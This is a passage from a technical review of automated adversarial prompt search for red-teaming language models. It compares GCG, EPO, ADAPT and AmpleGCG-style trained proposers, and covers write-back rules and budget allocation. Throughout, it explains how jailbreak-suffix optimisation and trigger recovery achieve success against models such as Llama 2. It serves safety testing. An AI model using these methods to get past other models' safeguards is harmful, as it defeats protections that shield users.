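It is harder to say which part of ADAPT explains its results. ADAPT differs from GCG in its starts, its edits, its selection rule and its treatment of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues tested their reasons for these choices in separate experiments on GCG instead of removing the parts from ADAPT one by one. The closest evidence on starts is that GCG starting from a model-written prompt beat GCG starting from random tokens 62% of the time. That test used an unusually good and an unusually bad prompt, so it may exaggerate how much a start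 matters. But neither prompt had gone through a beam search for the feature in question, whereas ADAPT's starts have.

GCG runs from the same prompt had a median spread of 0.20, so the result depends a lot on chance even with a good start. A tester with a limited number of runs should therefore try several fluent starts before refining any one at length.

### Why EPO wins one comparison and loses the other

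EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in Graham and colleagues' experiment, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in Cardoso and colleagues'. Both experiments used internal features of Gemma 2 2B, but they had little else in common.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| GCG's attempts | Three runs with one prompt each | Six prompts in parallel, best one counts |
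| EPO's population | Eight prompts, three runs | Six prompts |
| Layers | 15 and above | Six layers from 3 to 25 |
| Activation measured | Highest at any token | At the last token |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| EPO ahead of GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The fluency limits account for part of the difference. Only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs fell within them, and for about a fifth of the features GCG had no acceptable output. The win rate appears to leave those features out, so it reflects GCG's readable outputs rather than its strongest ones.

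But the fluency limits do not fully explain EPO's advantage. When Graham and colleagues included every output, EPO's average activation was 3.3 times the dataset maximum and GCG's was 2.2 times, even though EPO's average included the fluent prompts that it keeps at the expense of activation. When the objective was average activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of features under the same fluency limits, which would not happen if the limits simply favoured EPO.

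The number of independent attempts is probably as important. If a single search has a 30% chance of reaching a high activation, the best of six independent searches has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶). EPO's six prompts are not independent, because selection across the whole population soon fills it with variations on one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues liken EPO to a single GCG search that spends the rest of its computation on more fluent versions of the same text. Their results therefore mostly show that six separate searches beat one search with six related prompts.

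Graham and colleagues' setup favoured EPO in the opposite way, by treating GCG as EPO with a population of one. Unless they raised the number of variants per prompt to compensate, GCG tested an eighth as many candidates as EPO in each round.

The choice of layers also helped GCG in one experiment and hurt it in the other. Cardoso and colleagues found GCG strongest in the early layers, which Graham and colleagues left out. Finally, the two versions of EPO were different algorithms. Cardoso and colleagues' version could insert and delete tokens and used the model's predictions. They also raised the largest fluency weight from 10 to 15, so one of its six places went to prompts for which fluency counted far more than activation.

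Given these differences, the two results are compatible. EPO is a reasonable choice for a tester who needs readable prompts from a single search. Several independent GCG searches are better for a tester who needs the highest activation, whether or not the prompt is readable. Neither experiment shows which method would do better with the same features, number of candidates and number of independent starts.

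These results also don't show which hybrid is best. Cardoso and colleagues describe EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting but compare ADAPT only with plain EPO, and they consider methods that call an external language model to require too many resources for studying one feature at a time. ADAPT's 78.6% against EPO isn't comparable with EPO-Inpainting's 60%, because only the first figure includes garbled prompts. To find out whether a hybrid's proposals help, a tester should run the same search without them, using the same starting points and running time, and score both sets of outputs with and without a fluency limit.

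### Training the proposer in advance

The proposers described so far retain nothing from one search to the next. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained one on the results of earlier GCG runs. They first examined the candidates that GCG tests and then discards. On 30 test requests, GCG's lowest-loss candidate succeeded against Llama 2 in 20% of cases. When they tried every candidate from the same runs, at least one succeeded in 77% of cases. Making many more attempts always raises the success rate, but the runs contained thousands of successes per request, so GCG was clearly discarding many candidates that worked.

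The lowest loss is a poor guide because it averages over all the tokens of the chosen reply, while the first token largely determines how the reply continues. Suppose the chosen reply has ten tokens. If the first has a probability of 5% and the other nine have 99%, the average loss is 0.31. If all ten have a probability of 60%, the average loss is 0.51. A search that minimizes loss would select the first input, although the model will probably begin with a different token and continue differently. With the second input, each token of the chosen reply is the model's most likely next token.

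Liao and Sun filtered the candidates with a keyword check and a judge model, then trained a language model to produce the successful ones from the request alone. The trained model wrote hundreds of new candidates in seconds, while GCG needs hours. It succeeded on nearly all of 100 new requests, although the search that supplied its training data had failed on more than half of them. A direct successor, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), was designed to succeed more often with fewer attempts.

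A proposer trained only on strings from gradient search is useful to a hybrid mainly because it is fast. It learns to write the same kind of garbled string and rarely sees the tokens that the gradient undervalues, so it is less likely than an ordinary language model to find what gradient search misses. Liao and Sun found their proposer's outputs more varied than GCG's, but they measured variety by the number of edits needed to turn one string into another, and two meaningless strings can differ in every character and still exploit the same weakness.

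Later work has mostly trained proposers to write natural language. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use the fact that it is easier to get a reply from a prompt than to find a prompt that produces a given reply. They took a million passages of web text, had the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, continue each one, and trained a proposer to predict the passage from the continuation. In a second stage, the proposer wrote several prompts for each continuation, and training favoured those that made the continuation more likely. The first stage uses no search, and the second uses the proposer's own attempts as its search results.

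The second stage raised the scores but narrowed the proposer's output. It often settled on asking the target model to repeat the wanted text, which works but reveals little. Li and colleagues then ran further rounds with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written:

reward = log P(y | x) − 0.5 × log P_earlier(x | y),

where x is the prompt, y is the wanted text, and P_earlier is the probability that the proposers from earlier rounds would write x. Suppose a request to repeat the text scores −0.5 on the first term and has an earlier log probability of −2. Its reward is 0.5. A less effective but unfamiliar prompt that scores −1.2 and has an earlier log probability of −10 gets a reward of 3.8, so training now favours it.

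They tested each stage on 4,096 harmless passages.

| Proposer | Average score | Best score per passage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After the second stage | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds with the penalty, combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

Scores closer to zero are better, and higher entropy means more variety. The combined proposers' prompts are worse on average than the second-stage proposer's, but their best prompt is better. A hybrid that checks every proposal on the target model depends more on the best proposal than on the average one, so it should benefit from the variety. Li and colleagues also report much higher success rates than GCG on harmful requests, but the GCG figures come from an older model and a different set of test requests, so the comparison doesn't show which method is stronger.

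Other projects train proposers by reinforcement learning alone. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the usual setup, which rewards the proposer for replies that a judge rates as toxic and penalizes it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty keeps the text natural, but it also keeps the proposer close to what the reference model tends to write. *Learning to Attack and Defend* alternates between training an attacker and a defender. It reports the same narrowing that Li and colleagues saw, which may leave the defender unprepared for unfamiliar attacks.

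Training on search results may not be necessary. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) fixes a reply and has a diffusion language model fill in the prompt. The share of proposals that work depends on the model's training data. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, points out that developers usually filter harmful text from this data, so the proposals may be unreliable for the behaviours a tester wants to find.

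### From a strong activation to an unsafe reply

The evidence for EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and ADAPT comes mainly from feature activation, which measures how well a search can excite a chosen part of a model, not how many unsafe behaviours it can find. ContextBench includes a few features for behaviours such as refusal, but others respond to semicolons, numerals or references to celebrities. A hybrid that does better on these features is a stronger optimiser, which should also help with a safety-related feature if the tester has identified one.

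A found prompt shows that a particular text causes a particular activation. Cardoso and colleagues see this as an advantage over collecting examples from a dataset, where a feature may appear to respond to a topic only because the topic often occurs with something else. The prompt does not by itself show whether the activation changes the model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that determining this requires changing the feature directly and measuring the effect on the output.

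Part of the answer can be read from the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the tokens that a feature recognises in the input from those that it promotes in the output. If d is the direction that a feature adds to the model's internal state, a is its activation, and u is the output direction for some token, the feature's direct effect on that token's logit is roughly

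Δlogit ≈ a (d · u),

leaving aside the normalisation that the model applies before its output. With an activation of 5 and a product d · u of 0.4, the logit rises by 2, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7. With a product of zero, even a very high activation has no direct effect on that token, though it may still have an indirect one through later layers.

A feature that recognises insults, for example, may not make the model more likely to write them. Maximising its activation would produce texts full of insults, but the model might answer all of them politely. The tester would then have learned what the feature detects without finding a failure.

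Inferring behaviour from activations is even less certain when the activations are extreme. On average, Graham and colleagues' fluent outputs reached more than three times the highest activation in their dataset examples. A reply that appears only at such levels may never occur in ordinary use, even if the prompt is readable.

A tester who finds a prompt that strongly activates a feature should first check whether the target model's reply is unsafe. If it is, the tester should run the same prompt with the feature suppressed. If the reply is no longer unsafe, that is evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour, and it is worth searching further on that feature. If the reply is still unsafe, the prompt has still exposed a failure, but the feature did not cause it. The tester should repeat this comparison on several prompts, because changing a feature can have different effects on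 different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reviews earlier experiments that found this, including cases where the effect was the opposite of the intended one.

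## Whether refined text should replace the proposal it came from

After gradient search improves a proposal, a hybrid has both the proposer's original text and an edited version with a better score. The choice of which one to add to the population matters because the proposer bases its next suggestions on the texts there. Researchers on memetic algorithms have studied the same choice for more than thirty years, and in their experiments the better option varies with the problem.

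### Two rules and a mixture

Write-back, or Lamarckian search, puts the edited text into the population. Baldwinian search keeps the original but credits it with the edited text's score. The names come from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, and James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that learning can affect which animals survive even if their offspring inherit none of it. In a hybrid, one cycle would run as follows:

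1. The proposer writes a text x.
2. Gradient search edits a copy of x for a fixed number of rounds and returns x′.
3. The target model scores x′, which gives f(x′).
4. The program saves x′ in a separate list of finds.
5. Under write-back, the program adds x′ to the population with the score f(x′). Under the Baldwinian rule, it adds x with the score f(x′).
6. The program drops the entries with the lowest scores, and the proposer reads the rest before it writes again.

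A mixed rule changes only step 5. With probability p, it replaces the proposal with the refined text, and otherwise it keeps the original. Setting p = 1 gives Lamarckian search, and p = 0 gives Baldwinian search. Step 4 matters most under the Baldwinian rule, because the best inputs never enter the population and the program would lose them without this step.

Suppose gradient search raises proposal A's activation from 2 to 9 and proposal B's from 5 to 6. An evolutionary algorithm without local search would prefer B. Write-back and Baldwinian search both prefer A, but write-back passes on the edited version, while Baldwinian search passes on A as the proposer wrote it.

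### How write-back narrows a population

Whitley's *Genetic Algorithms and Local Search* gives a small example of how quickly write-back can reduce a population's variety. It uses the 16 possible strings of four bits. The best is 1111, with a score of 30, and the only other local optimum is 0000, with 28. Local search flips whichever bit raises the score most. If a population starts with equal numbers of all 16 strings, one step of local search with write-back leaves only five distinct strings. After a second step, 11/16 of the population is 0000 and 5/16 is 1111.

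Combining the survivors doesn't restore the variety. Joining the front of one optimum to the back of the other can produce six different children. Local search turns four of them into 0000 and only two into 1111, so these pairings favor the worse optimum. Selection favors the better one, but its score of 30 is only 7% higher than 28. *Parametrization and Balancing Local and Global Search* (Sudholt, 2018) describes the same problem more generally, noting that a memetic algorithm tends to find the same optimum repeatedly when local search is too strong.

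A population in that state may achieve little more than separate local searches would. Whitley also reports a test on 32 problems of matching a line drawing to the lines in an image. A hybrid that wrote its improvements back reached 95% reliability sooner than repeated local search on 12 problems and later on 18.

### Experiments on graphs

Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) compared both rules, the mixture and plain evolution on two problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The first problem is to find the largest independent set, a selection of points with no line between any two of them. The second, maximum cut, is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. They used six datasets with 7,500 test graphs each and gave every run 40,000 evaluations.

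Keeping the originals worked better on the independent-set problem. In large Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every pair of points has the same chance of being joined, the mean score was 42.06 for Baldwinian search, 37.79 for Lamarckian search and 30.73 without local search. On maximum cut, Baldwinian and Lamarckian search tied. The mixed rule had no consistent advantage over either.

The independent-set result is weaker evidence about local search than these figures suggest, because its improvement step was a repair procedure, not a full local search. Gradient search over tokens is more like the maximum-cut experiment, where the choice of rule made no difference to the score. The comparison also gave both methods the same number of evaluations, although their running times differed. On one dataset of large graphs, an independent-set run took 19.7 seconds with Baldwinian search and 3.4 seconds with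 Lamarckian search, so the Lamarckian version could have done nearly six times as many evaluations in the same time.

Benito and colleagues measured each population's variety as the average number of positions at which two members differ. Baldwinian populations stayed more varied than Lamarckian ones throughout the runs. Plain evolution also kept a more varied population than Lamarckian search but scored lower, so variety alone did not guarantee good results. Benito and colleagues also counted the different best-scoring solutions each run found, and the results were opposite on the two problems.

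| Problem and graphs | No local search | Baldwinian | Lamarckian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sets, large Erdős–Rényi | 1.5 | 94.9 | 24.2 |
| Independent sets, large Barabási–Albert | 1.7 | 6,055 | 330 |
| Maximum cut, large Erdős–Rényi | 3.7 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Maximum cut, large Barabási–Albert | 405 | 2,253 | 27,529 |

In Barabási–Albert graphs, a few points have many connections. The 27,529 cuts in the last row came from a population with very little variety, so most were presumably small variations on one another. A red-teamer who counts distinct strings could likewise mistake thousands of near-copies for thousands of different failures.

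When Benito and colleagues tuned each method separately, the best settings also differed in how often they combined parents. On independent sets, the best Baldwinian settings combined two parents to make at least 90% of new candidates. The best Lamarckian settings never combined parents on five of the six datasets. One explanation is that combining parents adds little once a population has narrowed. If so, a proposer that reads several prompts at once and looks for what they have in common may also gain little from a narrowed population.

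### Crossing a deceptive block

Benito and colleagues also proved how long each kind of search takes on a function designed to lead it away from the optimum. The function scores a string of n bits from left to right in blocks of k bits. Each block of all ones earns k points, until the first block that contains a 0. That block earns k − 1 points minus one point for every 1 in it, and the blocks after it earn nothing. Adding a 1 to that block therefore lowers the score unless it completes the block.

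With blocks of three and only the last block unsolved, that block contributes these points:

| Block | Own points | Local search leads to | Points after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 000 | 2 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 1 | 000 | 2 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 0 | 111 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | 111 | 3 |

Suppose a three-bit block in a 30-bit string is at 000, and mutation flips each bit with probability 1/30. These estimates ignore changes to other blocks. Plain evolution rejects blocks with one or two ones, so all three bits have to flip at once, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. In Lamarckian search, only two bits have to flip at once, because local search then flips the third. This happens about once in 300 attempts. If only one bit flips, local search undoes the flip and writes 000 back.

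Baldwinian search can make the flips one at a time. A block with a single 1 has the same Baldwinian score as 000, so the search accepts it and can drift between the two. From a block with a single 1, one more flip can reach a score of 3. The whole crossing takes about 30 attempts on average.

The full function has n/k such traps. For a fixed block length k, Benito and colleagues proved that the expected number of iterations grows as nᵏ⁺¹ for plain evolution, nᵏ for Lamarckian search and n² for Baldwinian search. The theorem covers a search that keeps one parent at a time, not a population. It also leaves out constant factors. For Baldwinian search, the proof's bound includes a factor of 2ᵏ for each block, because the search has to drift to the right combination by chance.

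### Counting the cost of local search

Comparing the methods by iteration is unfair because plain evolution makes one evaluation per iteration, while the other two methods run a whole local search. Benito and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison under the pessimistic assumption that each step of local search tries all n single-bit changes and so takes n evaluations.

A Lamarckian parent is already a local optimum. Mutation changes only a few of its bits, so local search needs only a few steps and each iteration takes about n evaluations. A Baldwinian parent may have one wrong bit in many of the blocks that count as solved, because local search corrects those bits before scoring and the program then discards the corrections. In the long run, a constant share of the solved blocks has a wrong bit. Each local search then takes about n steps, or n² evaluations, and the total grows as n⁴.

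| Block length | No local search | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| 4 | n⁵ | n⁵ | n⁴ |
| 5 | n⁶ | n⁶ | n⁴ |

Keeping originals is therefore the slowest choice for the shortest traps and the fastest for long ones. Using fewer evaluations per local search would help the Lamarckian version only up to a point. Even if a complete local search took one evaluation, Lamarckian search would still need about nᵏ evaluations, which is more than n⁴ for blocks of five or longer.

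This adds to an older result. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, modelled a simple genetic algorithm and showed that on some functions, plain and Lamarckian search settle on the same local optimum while Baldwinian search reaches the global one. Both results prove that keeping the originals can help a search escape local optima, but neither shows how often real problems contain local optima of the kind where this helps.

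### Evidence for writing back

Write-back does better in experiments on less deceptive problems. *Empirical Investigation of the Benefits of Partial Lamarckianism* tested eleven write-back rates from 0% to 100%, along with a genetic algorithm that had no local search, on 19 problems. Each setting was run 30 times, with up to a million evaluations per run. Full write-back ranked first for solution quality on all 19 problems, sometimes tied with other settings. Pure Baldwinian search (0% write-back) ranked first on only nine. On most of the other ten, writing back 5% of the improvements was enough to reach the top rank.

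Speed depended much more on the problem. On the ten-variable Griewank function, the fastest write-back rates were 10% or less, and full write-back ranked sixth. On the 20-variable Rastrigin function, pure Baldwinian search ranked sixth, and every rate from 40% up ranked first. Rates of 20% and 40% ranked third or better on every problem, so Houck and colleagues consider them the safest choice. They cannot explain why these rates did best.

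Studies that improve candidates by following gradients are closer to a red-teaming hybrid. In symbolic regression, an evolutionary algorithm searches for a formula that fits data, and gradient descent can adjust the numbers in each formula. *Revisiting Gradient-Based Local Search in Symbolic Regression* reports that a small amount of this adjustment improved the whole population if the program wrote the adjusted numbers back at least some of the time, but that never writing them back hindered evolution. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2006) compares the two rules for evolving small neural networks. Baldwinian search found the networks with the lowest error, but they were larger and took longer to find. Lamarckian search found the smallest networks, and their error was still low.

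The disagreement with the graph experiments is smaller than it seems. A formula with badly chosen numbers is hard to use as a starting point, and its adjusted version is still an ordinary formula, so write-back loses little. Write-back should lose more when local search moves many different candidates to the same point, as in Whitley's example, or damages something the next step needs.

### Choosing a rule for prompts

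EPO-Assist replaces GPT-4o's original prompts with the edited versions and shows those to GPT-4o. Graham and colleagues did not compare this with keeping the originals, so what follows about prompts is inferred from other problems.

The clearest reason to hesitate before replacing a proposal with its refined text is readability. Local search always leaves a bit string valid, but gradient edits can turn a sentence into gibberish, and a language model shown gibberish as an example of success may imitate it. EPO-Assist produced less fluent results with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini, which strayed further from the edited prompts. This may reflect such imitation, but the comparison changed the model and not the update rule.

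A proposer may also imitate refined examples too closely. Sudholt describes a similar effect in ant colony optimisation, which draws new candidates from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards the best candidate so far. If local search has moved the best candidate a long way, the distribution jumps to a different region without exploring the path between. On one artificial function, this changed the running time from polynomial to exponential. On a slightly different function, it had the reverse effect because it helped the search leave a local optimum. A proposer that reads only refined prompts could make the same kind of jump, and it would be hard to predict whether that would help or hurt the search.

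However, keeping the originals withholds information from the proposer. In EPO-Assist's story tasks, the tokens that gradient search inserted were GPT-4o's main clue to the wanted word. Suppose a feature fires on the number "1", the proposer writes a sentence about a film star, and gradient search inserts a "1" that raises the activation from 0 to 12. The proposer sees the "1" under write-back, but under the Baldwinian rule it sees only the original sentence with a score of 12, and may well conclude that the feature responds to celebrities.

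The scores may also stop distinguishing between proposals. If gradient search can insert a "1" into almost any sentence, almost every original gets a score of about 12, and selection has no basis for choosing between them. Similar scores let Baldwinian search drift out of a trap in the deceptive-blocks function, but they can remove a proposer's only guidance.

Write-back also avoids repeating work. The 50 gradient steps between EPO-Assist's calls to GPT-4o take about 53 seconds on the hardware that Graham and colleagues used, compared with 6.8 seconds for the call. With write-back, a useful token found in the first 50 rounds can survive to the end of the run. If the program restored the originals before each call, every new proposal would start without the earlier edits, and no prompt would receive more than 50 rounds of refinement.

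Write-back saves this work only if the proposer preserves the edits. The same condition applies to robots that can inherit a controller their parent has learned. In *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026) point out that this inheritance relies on parent and offspring having similar bodies, and that searching for unusual bodies may make it less effective. A proposer that paraphrases lightly will keep most of the useful tokens, but if it switches to a new topic it will lose them, and the hybrid will have to refine the new text from the beginning with or without write-back.

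The theorem gives little reason to expect Baldwinian search to recover planted triggers. A random block of three bits has a one in two chance of containing at least two ones, so drifting soon reaches a block that local search can finish. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a random triple has only about a one in 833 million chance of matching at least two tokens of a three-token password at fixed positions, so drifting has practically no chance of finding such a triple. Baldwinian search is more promising for the two-token words that block EPO's single edits, but these resemble blocks of two, where Lamarckian search needs no more iterations and fewer evaluations.

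A sensible starting point for a hybrid is to replace the proposal with the edited text when that text is still readable, and to keep the original otherwise. With each original it keeps, the program can tell the proposer which tokens gradient search changed and how much the score rose, so the proposer can use that information without having to imitate garbled text. EPO-Inpainting already does something similar when it freezes the most effective tokens before a rewrite.

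A tester can check the choice by running the same proposer with write-back rates of 0%, 30% and 100%, using the same starting texts and running time. The comparison should cover both the best score and the variety of the saved results, because on the maximum cut problem the write-back rules tied on best score but differed widely in variety.

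## Dividing the budget between proposals and gradient steps

A hybrid that refines one proposal for 50 rounds could use the same computation to generate new proposals. In EPO-Assist, which alternates EPO's gradient edits with rewrites by GPT-4o, the gradient rounds take up about 89% of the running time. Whether this division is good depends on how often a new proposal leads to a better region and how much each further round of edits gains, both of which can change during a search.

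### How often to refine, and for how long

Memetic algorithms have two settings that divide the budget. The frequency of local search determines how many new candidates the program refines, and the length determines how many steps it spends on each. With 100 proposals, a program could refine all of them for five steps each or ten of them for 50 steps each. Both plans use 500 steps, but the second refines fewer starting points in order to improve each one much further.

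A tester has to choose the two settings together. Sudholt cites a study of factory scheduling in which p was the probability of refining a candidate and k was the number of neighbouring schedules the program examined in each step. The best results came when k × p was between 1 and 10, so with k = 50 the program would refine between 2% and 20% of candidates. That range probably applies only to the scheduling problem, but the trade-off between the settings is likely to be general.

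Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured a similar trade-off in searches where a language model rewrites computer programs to solve geometry problems. They fixed the number of model calls, at up to 512, and varied how many times the model rewrote the best program in each generation. Many generations with few rewrites worked well for packing 26 circles, while a more even split worked best for a problem about the distances between 16 points. Xing and colleagues suggest that more parallel attempts help when the model rarely finds a good approach. If 5% of first attempts use a good approach, ten attempts have a 40% chance of including one, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. If half of first attempts do, five attempts have a 97% chance, which leaves more calls for refinement.

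The program also has to choose which proposals to refine. Sudholt reports two objections, from a 1998 thesis by Land, to the obvious choice of refining the best-scoring ones. High-scoring candidates are often close to a local optimum, so they have the least to gain, and refining them makes them dominate the population even more. Land suggested giving each candidate a short trial and continuing where the gain per unit of effort is highest. Suppose five rounds raise proposal A's activation from 2 to 5 and proposal B's from 7 to 7.5. A gains 0.6 per round and B only 0.1, so the program would continue with A. These trials use computation, and early progress may not last. They also don't help when every trial shows no gain because the score is flat, as it is for most multi-token passwords.

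Local search should get a larger share of the budget when each step takes little computation. Sudholt mentions a route-planning study in which local search evaluated 300 times as many candidates per second as the evolutionary algorithm, because a small change to a route affects only a few distances. Token edits save less computation. Most language models process text from left to right, so the program can reuse its calculations only for tokens before the edit, and an edit to the first token forces it to recompute everything.

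### When a small change decides the outcome

Sudholt shows that no single setting is safe for every problem. He analysed a simple memetic algorithm on functions of n bits that he constructed. One function has a long path over a series of hills, with the best solutions close to the path partway up each hill. If local search runs for exactly D steps, it has a good chance of stopping beside these solutions, and a later mutation of two bits can reach one. With fewer steps, the new candidate scores worse than the existing ones and selection rejects it. If the search runs too long, it passes the best solutions and stops at the top of the hill, and the algorithm is very unlikely to return to them.

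With the right length, the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If the length is wrong by (log n)³ steps or more, the running time almost certainly grows faster than any power of n. An error of (log n)³ steps is small only for very long strings. For n = 1,000, it is about 990 steps, using base-2 logarithms.

Sudholt constructed a function on which halving the frequency of local search makes the running time exponential instead of polynomial. Each half of the string has its own path. Neighbouring points differ by one bit on the first path, where local search moves quickly, and by three bits on the second, where random mutation does better. The search finds the optimum if it completes the single-bit path first, and otherwise falls into a trap. Halving the frequency of local search causes it to complete the three-bit path first. Sudholt also constructed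 a similar function on which halving the frequency has the opposite effect.

Real objectives probably don't have this structure. The theorems show that testers can't rely on a setting that worked elsewhere, but they don't show that most searches depend on one exact value. Hybrids do face a risk like the one in the function with hills, though, because too many gradient rounds can garble a prompt that the proposer could have built on.

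### A learned operator beside plain ones

A program can adjust the division during the search instead of fixing it in advance. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2020) did this in *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* with DDE-Elites, a search that mixes a learned operator with plain ones. The task was to move the tip of a robot arm to each of 1,950 regions while keeping the joint angles as similar to one another as possible. The program saved the best solution for each region.

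The learned operator is a form of crossover. In every generation, DDE-Elites trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct the saved solutions. The reconstruction keeps mostly what good solutions have in common. The operator then averages a solution with its reconstruction, so if a joint is at 40 degrees in one and 20 in the other, the new candidate has it at 30. DDE-Elites also uses two plain operators. Ordinary mutation adds random noise to every joint, while line mutation compares two saved solutions and makes larger changes to the joints where they differ.

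The program chooses among nine mixes, each containing one or two of these operators. It uses the chosen mix to make 100 candidates and records how many are added to the saved solutions. A bandit rule, which balances repeating what has worked against trying alternatives, then uses these records to choose the next mix.

Gaier and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with a million evaluations per run. With 20 joints, line mutation alone did about as well as DDE-Elites. The learned crossover alone progressed well early but ended up worse than ordinary mutation, because it could only combine patterns that the search already had. With 200 joints, line mutation needed about ten times as many evaluations as with 20, while DDE-Elites slowed down only slightly, and its advantage was even larger with 1,000 joints. A proposer trained on earlier finds could have the same weakness as the learned crossover,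 and other operators would then have to supply the patterns missing from those finds.

The comparison is based on the number of evaluations and leaves out training time. Training the network took about 2.4 seconds, while evaluating 100 candidates on a 64-core machine took 0.2 seconds with 20 joints and 1.6 seconds with 1,000. Line mutation could therefore have made about 13 times as many evaluations as DDE-Elites in the same running time with 20 joints, and 2.5 times as many with 1,000. The learned operator is easiest to justify when evaluations take much longer than training.

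Gaier and colleagues expected the best mix to change during a run. At first, there are too few good solutions to learn from, so plain mutation should work better. The learned crossover should help most once the search has covered more regions. Later, when most saved solutions come from the crossover, mutation should become more useful again. They do not report how often the program chose each mix, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Line mutation alone sometimes beat DDE-Elites, even though the program could have chosen line mutation every time. They suspect the reward caused this, because it counted a tiny improvement as much as a large one.

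### Gradient steps that help mainly at the start

*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) provides better evidence on timing. PGA-MAP-Elites searches for many different ways for a simulated robot to walk. Each candidate is a neural network with about 20,000 parameters. Every generation produces 50 candidates by plain variation, 49 by a gradient operator, and one by copying a network trained only for high performance. The gradient operator takes a saved candidate through 50 steps along the gradient of another network that predicts future reward, so it is a local search on a surrogate.

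Flageat and colleagues varied the share of plain variation on four robots, with a million evaluations per run. They measured the total score of all saved candidates, which rises with their quality and variety.

| Share of plain variation | Total score compared with an even split |
|---|---|
| 100% | Lower on all four robots (p below 0.0005) |
| 75% | Lower on the four-legged robot (p = 0.005) |
| 25% | Lower on the two-legged walker (p = 0.0009) |
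| 0% | Lower on all four robots (p below 0.0005) |

The search needed both operators, but the exact share given to each affected the results much less. Flageat and colleagues consider an even split the best compromise.

Flageat and colleagues also counted how many candidates each operator added to the saved collection. The gradient operator and plain variation contributed about equally early in the run, but later the gradient operator added almost nothing while plain variation kept adding candidates. The early phase was shortest for the one-legged hopper and longest for the four-legged robot. They conclude that the gradient operator finds the region where good candidates lie, and that plain variation then explores it.

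This suggests that the program could save computation by using the gradient less later in the search. The experiment's budget includes only evaluations, so it leaves out the 50 gradient steps for each gradient candidate and the 300 steps per generation that train the reward predictor. Flageat and colleagues did not test turning the gradient operator off partway through a run, but they suggest changing the shares during the search as future work.

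A gradient operator can also be unhelpful from the start. Faldor, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*, studied robots that had to reach many places while using little energy. A robot uses the least energy when it stands still, so the gradient pushed every candidate towards standing still, and the program discarded most of the results. Faldor and colleagues then gave the reward predictor each candidate's target location, so the gradient could save energy without changing the destination. Across four tasks, the total score rose by 82% on average.

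In red-teaming too, an operator's value can change greatly during a run, so a tester should keep measuring it. But these results don't mean that a red-teaming hybrid should use gradient edits first. In the robot experiments, the gradient finds a good region and plain variation spreads out from there, whereas in most hybrids the proposer supplies the region and gradient search refines the text.

### Letting recent results set the division

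*TIDE* describes how researchers have automated this choice. *TIDE* (2026) explains that early methods chose operators in proportion to their recent rewards, and that later ones treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know which one pays best. UCB1, the rule in DDE-Elites, chooses the operator a with the highest value of

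Q(a) + √(2 ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the operator's average success per try, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and t is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the program gathers evidence about an operator, and grows slowly while the program uses others.

UCB1 assumes that success rates stay the same, but they changed in the robot experiments. Suppose an operator succeeds 30 times in its first 100 tries and never in the next 100. Its average success rate is still 0.15, although it has stopped being useful. DDE-Elites avoids this problem by counting only recent generations.

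The standard rule also assumes that every try uses the same amount of the budget. In the following invented example, one operator calls a large proposer and the other makes a small batch of token edits.

| | Large proposer | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 30 | 8 |
| Cost per try | 1 | 0.2 |
| Successes per unit of cost | 0.30 | 0.40 |

After 200 tries, the bonus for each operator is √(2 ln 200 / 100), or about 0.33. UCB1 therefore gives the proposer 0.63 and the edits 0.41, and chooses the proposer. But one proposal uses as much of the budget as five batches of edits. Dividing each value by the budget used per try, with one proposal as the unit, gives 0.63 for the proposer and 2.03 for the edits, so the program chooses the edits. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) makes a similar correction in searches where a language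 model proposes solutions. It adjusts the credit for each action according to how much of the budget the action actually used and how much remains.

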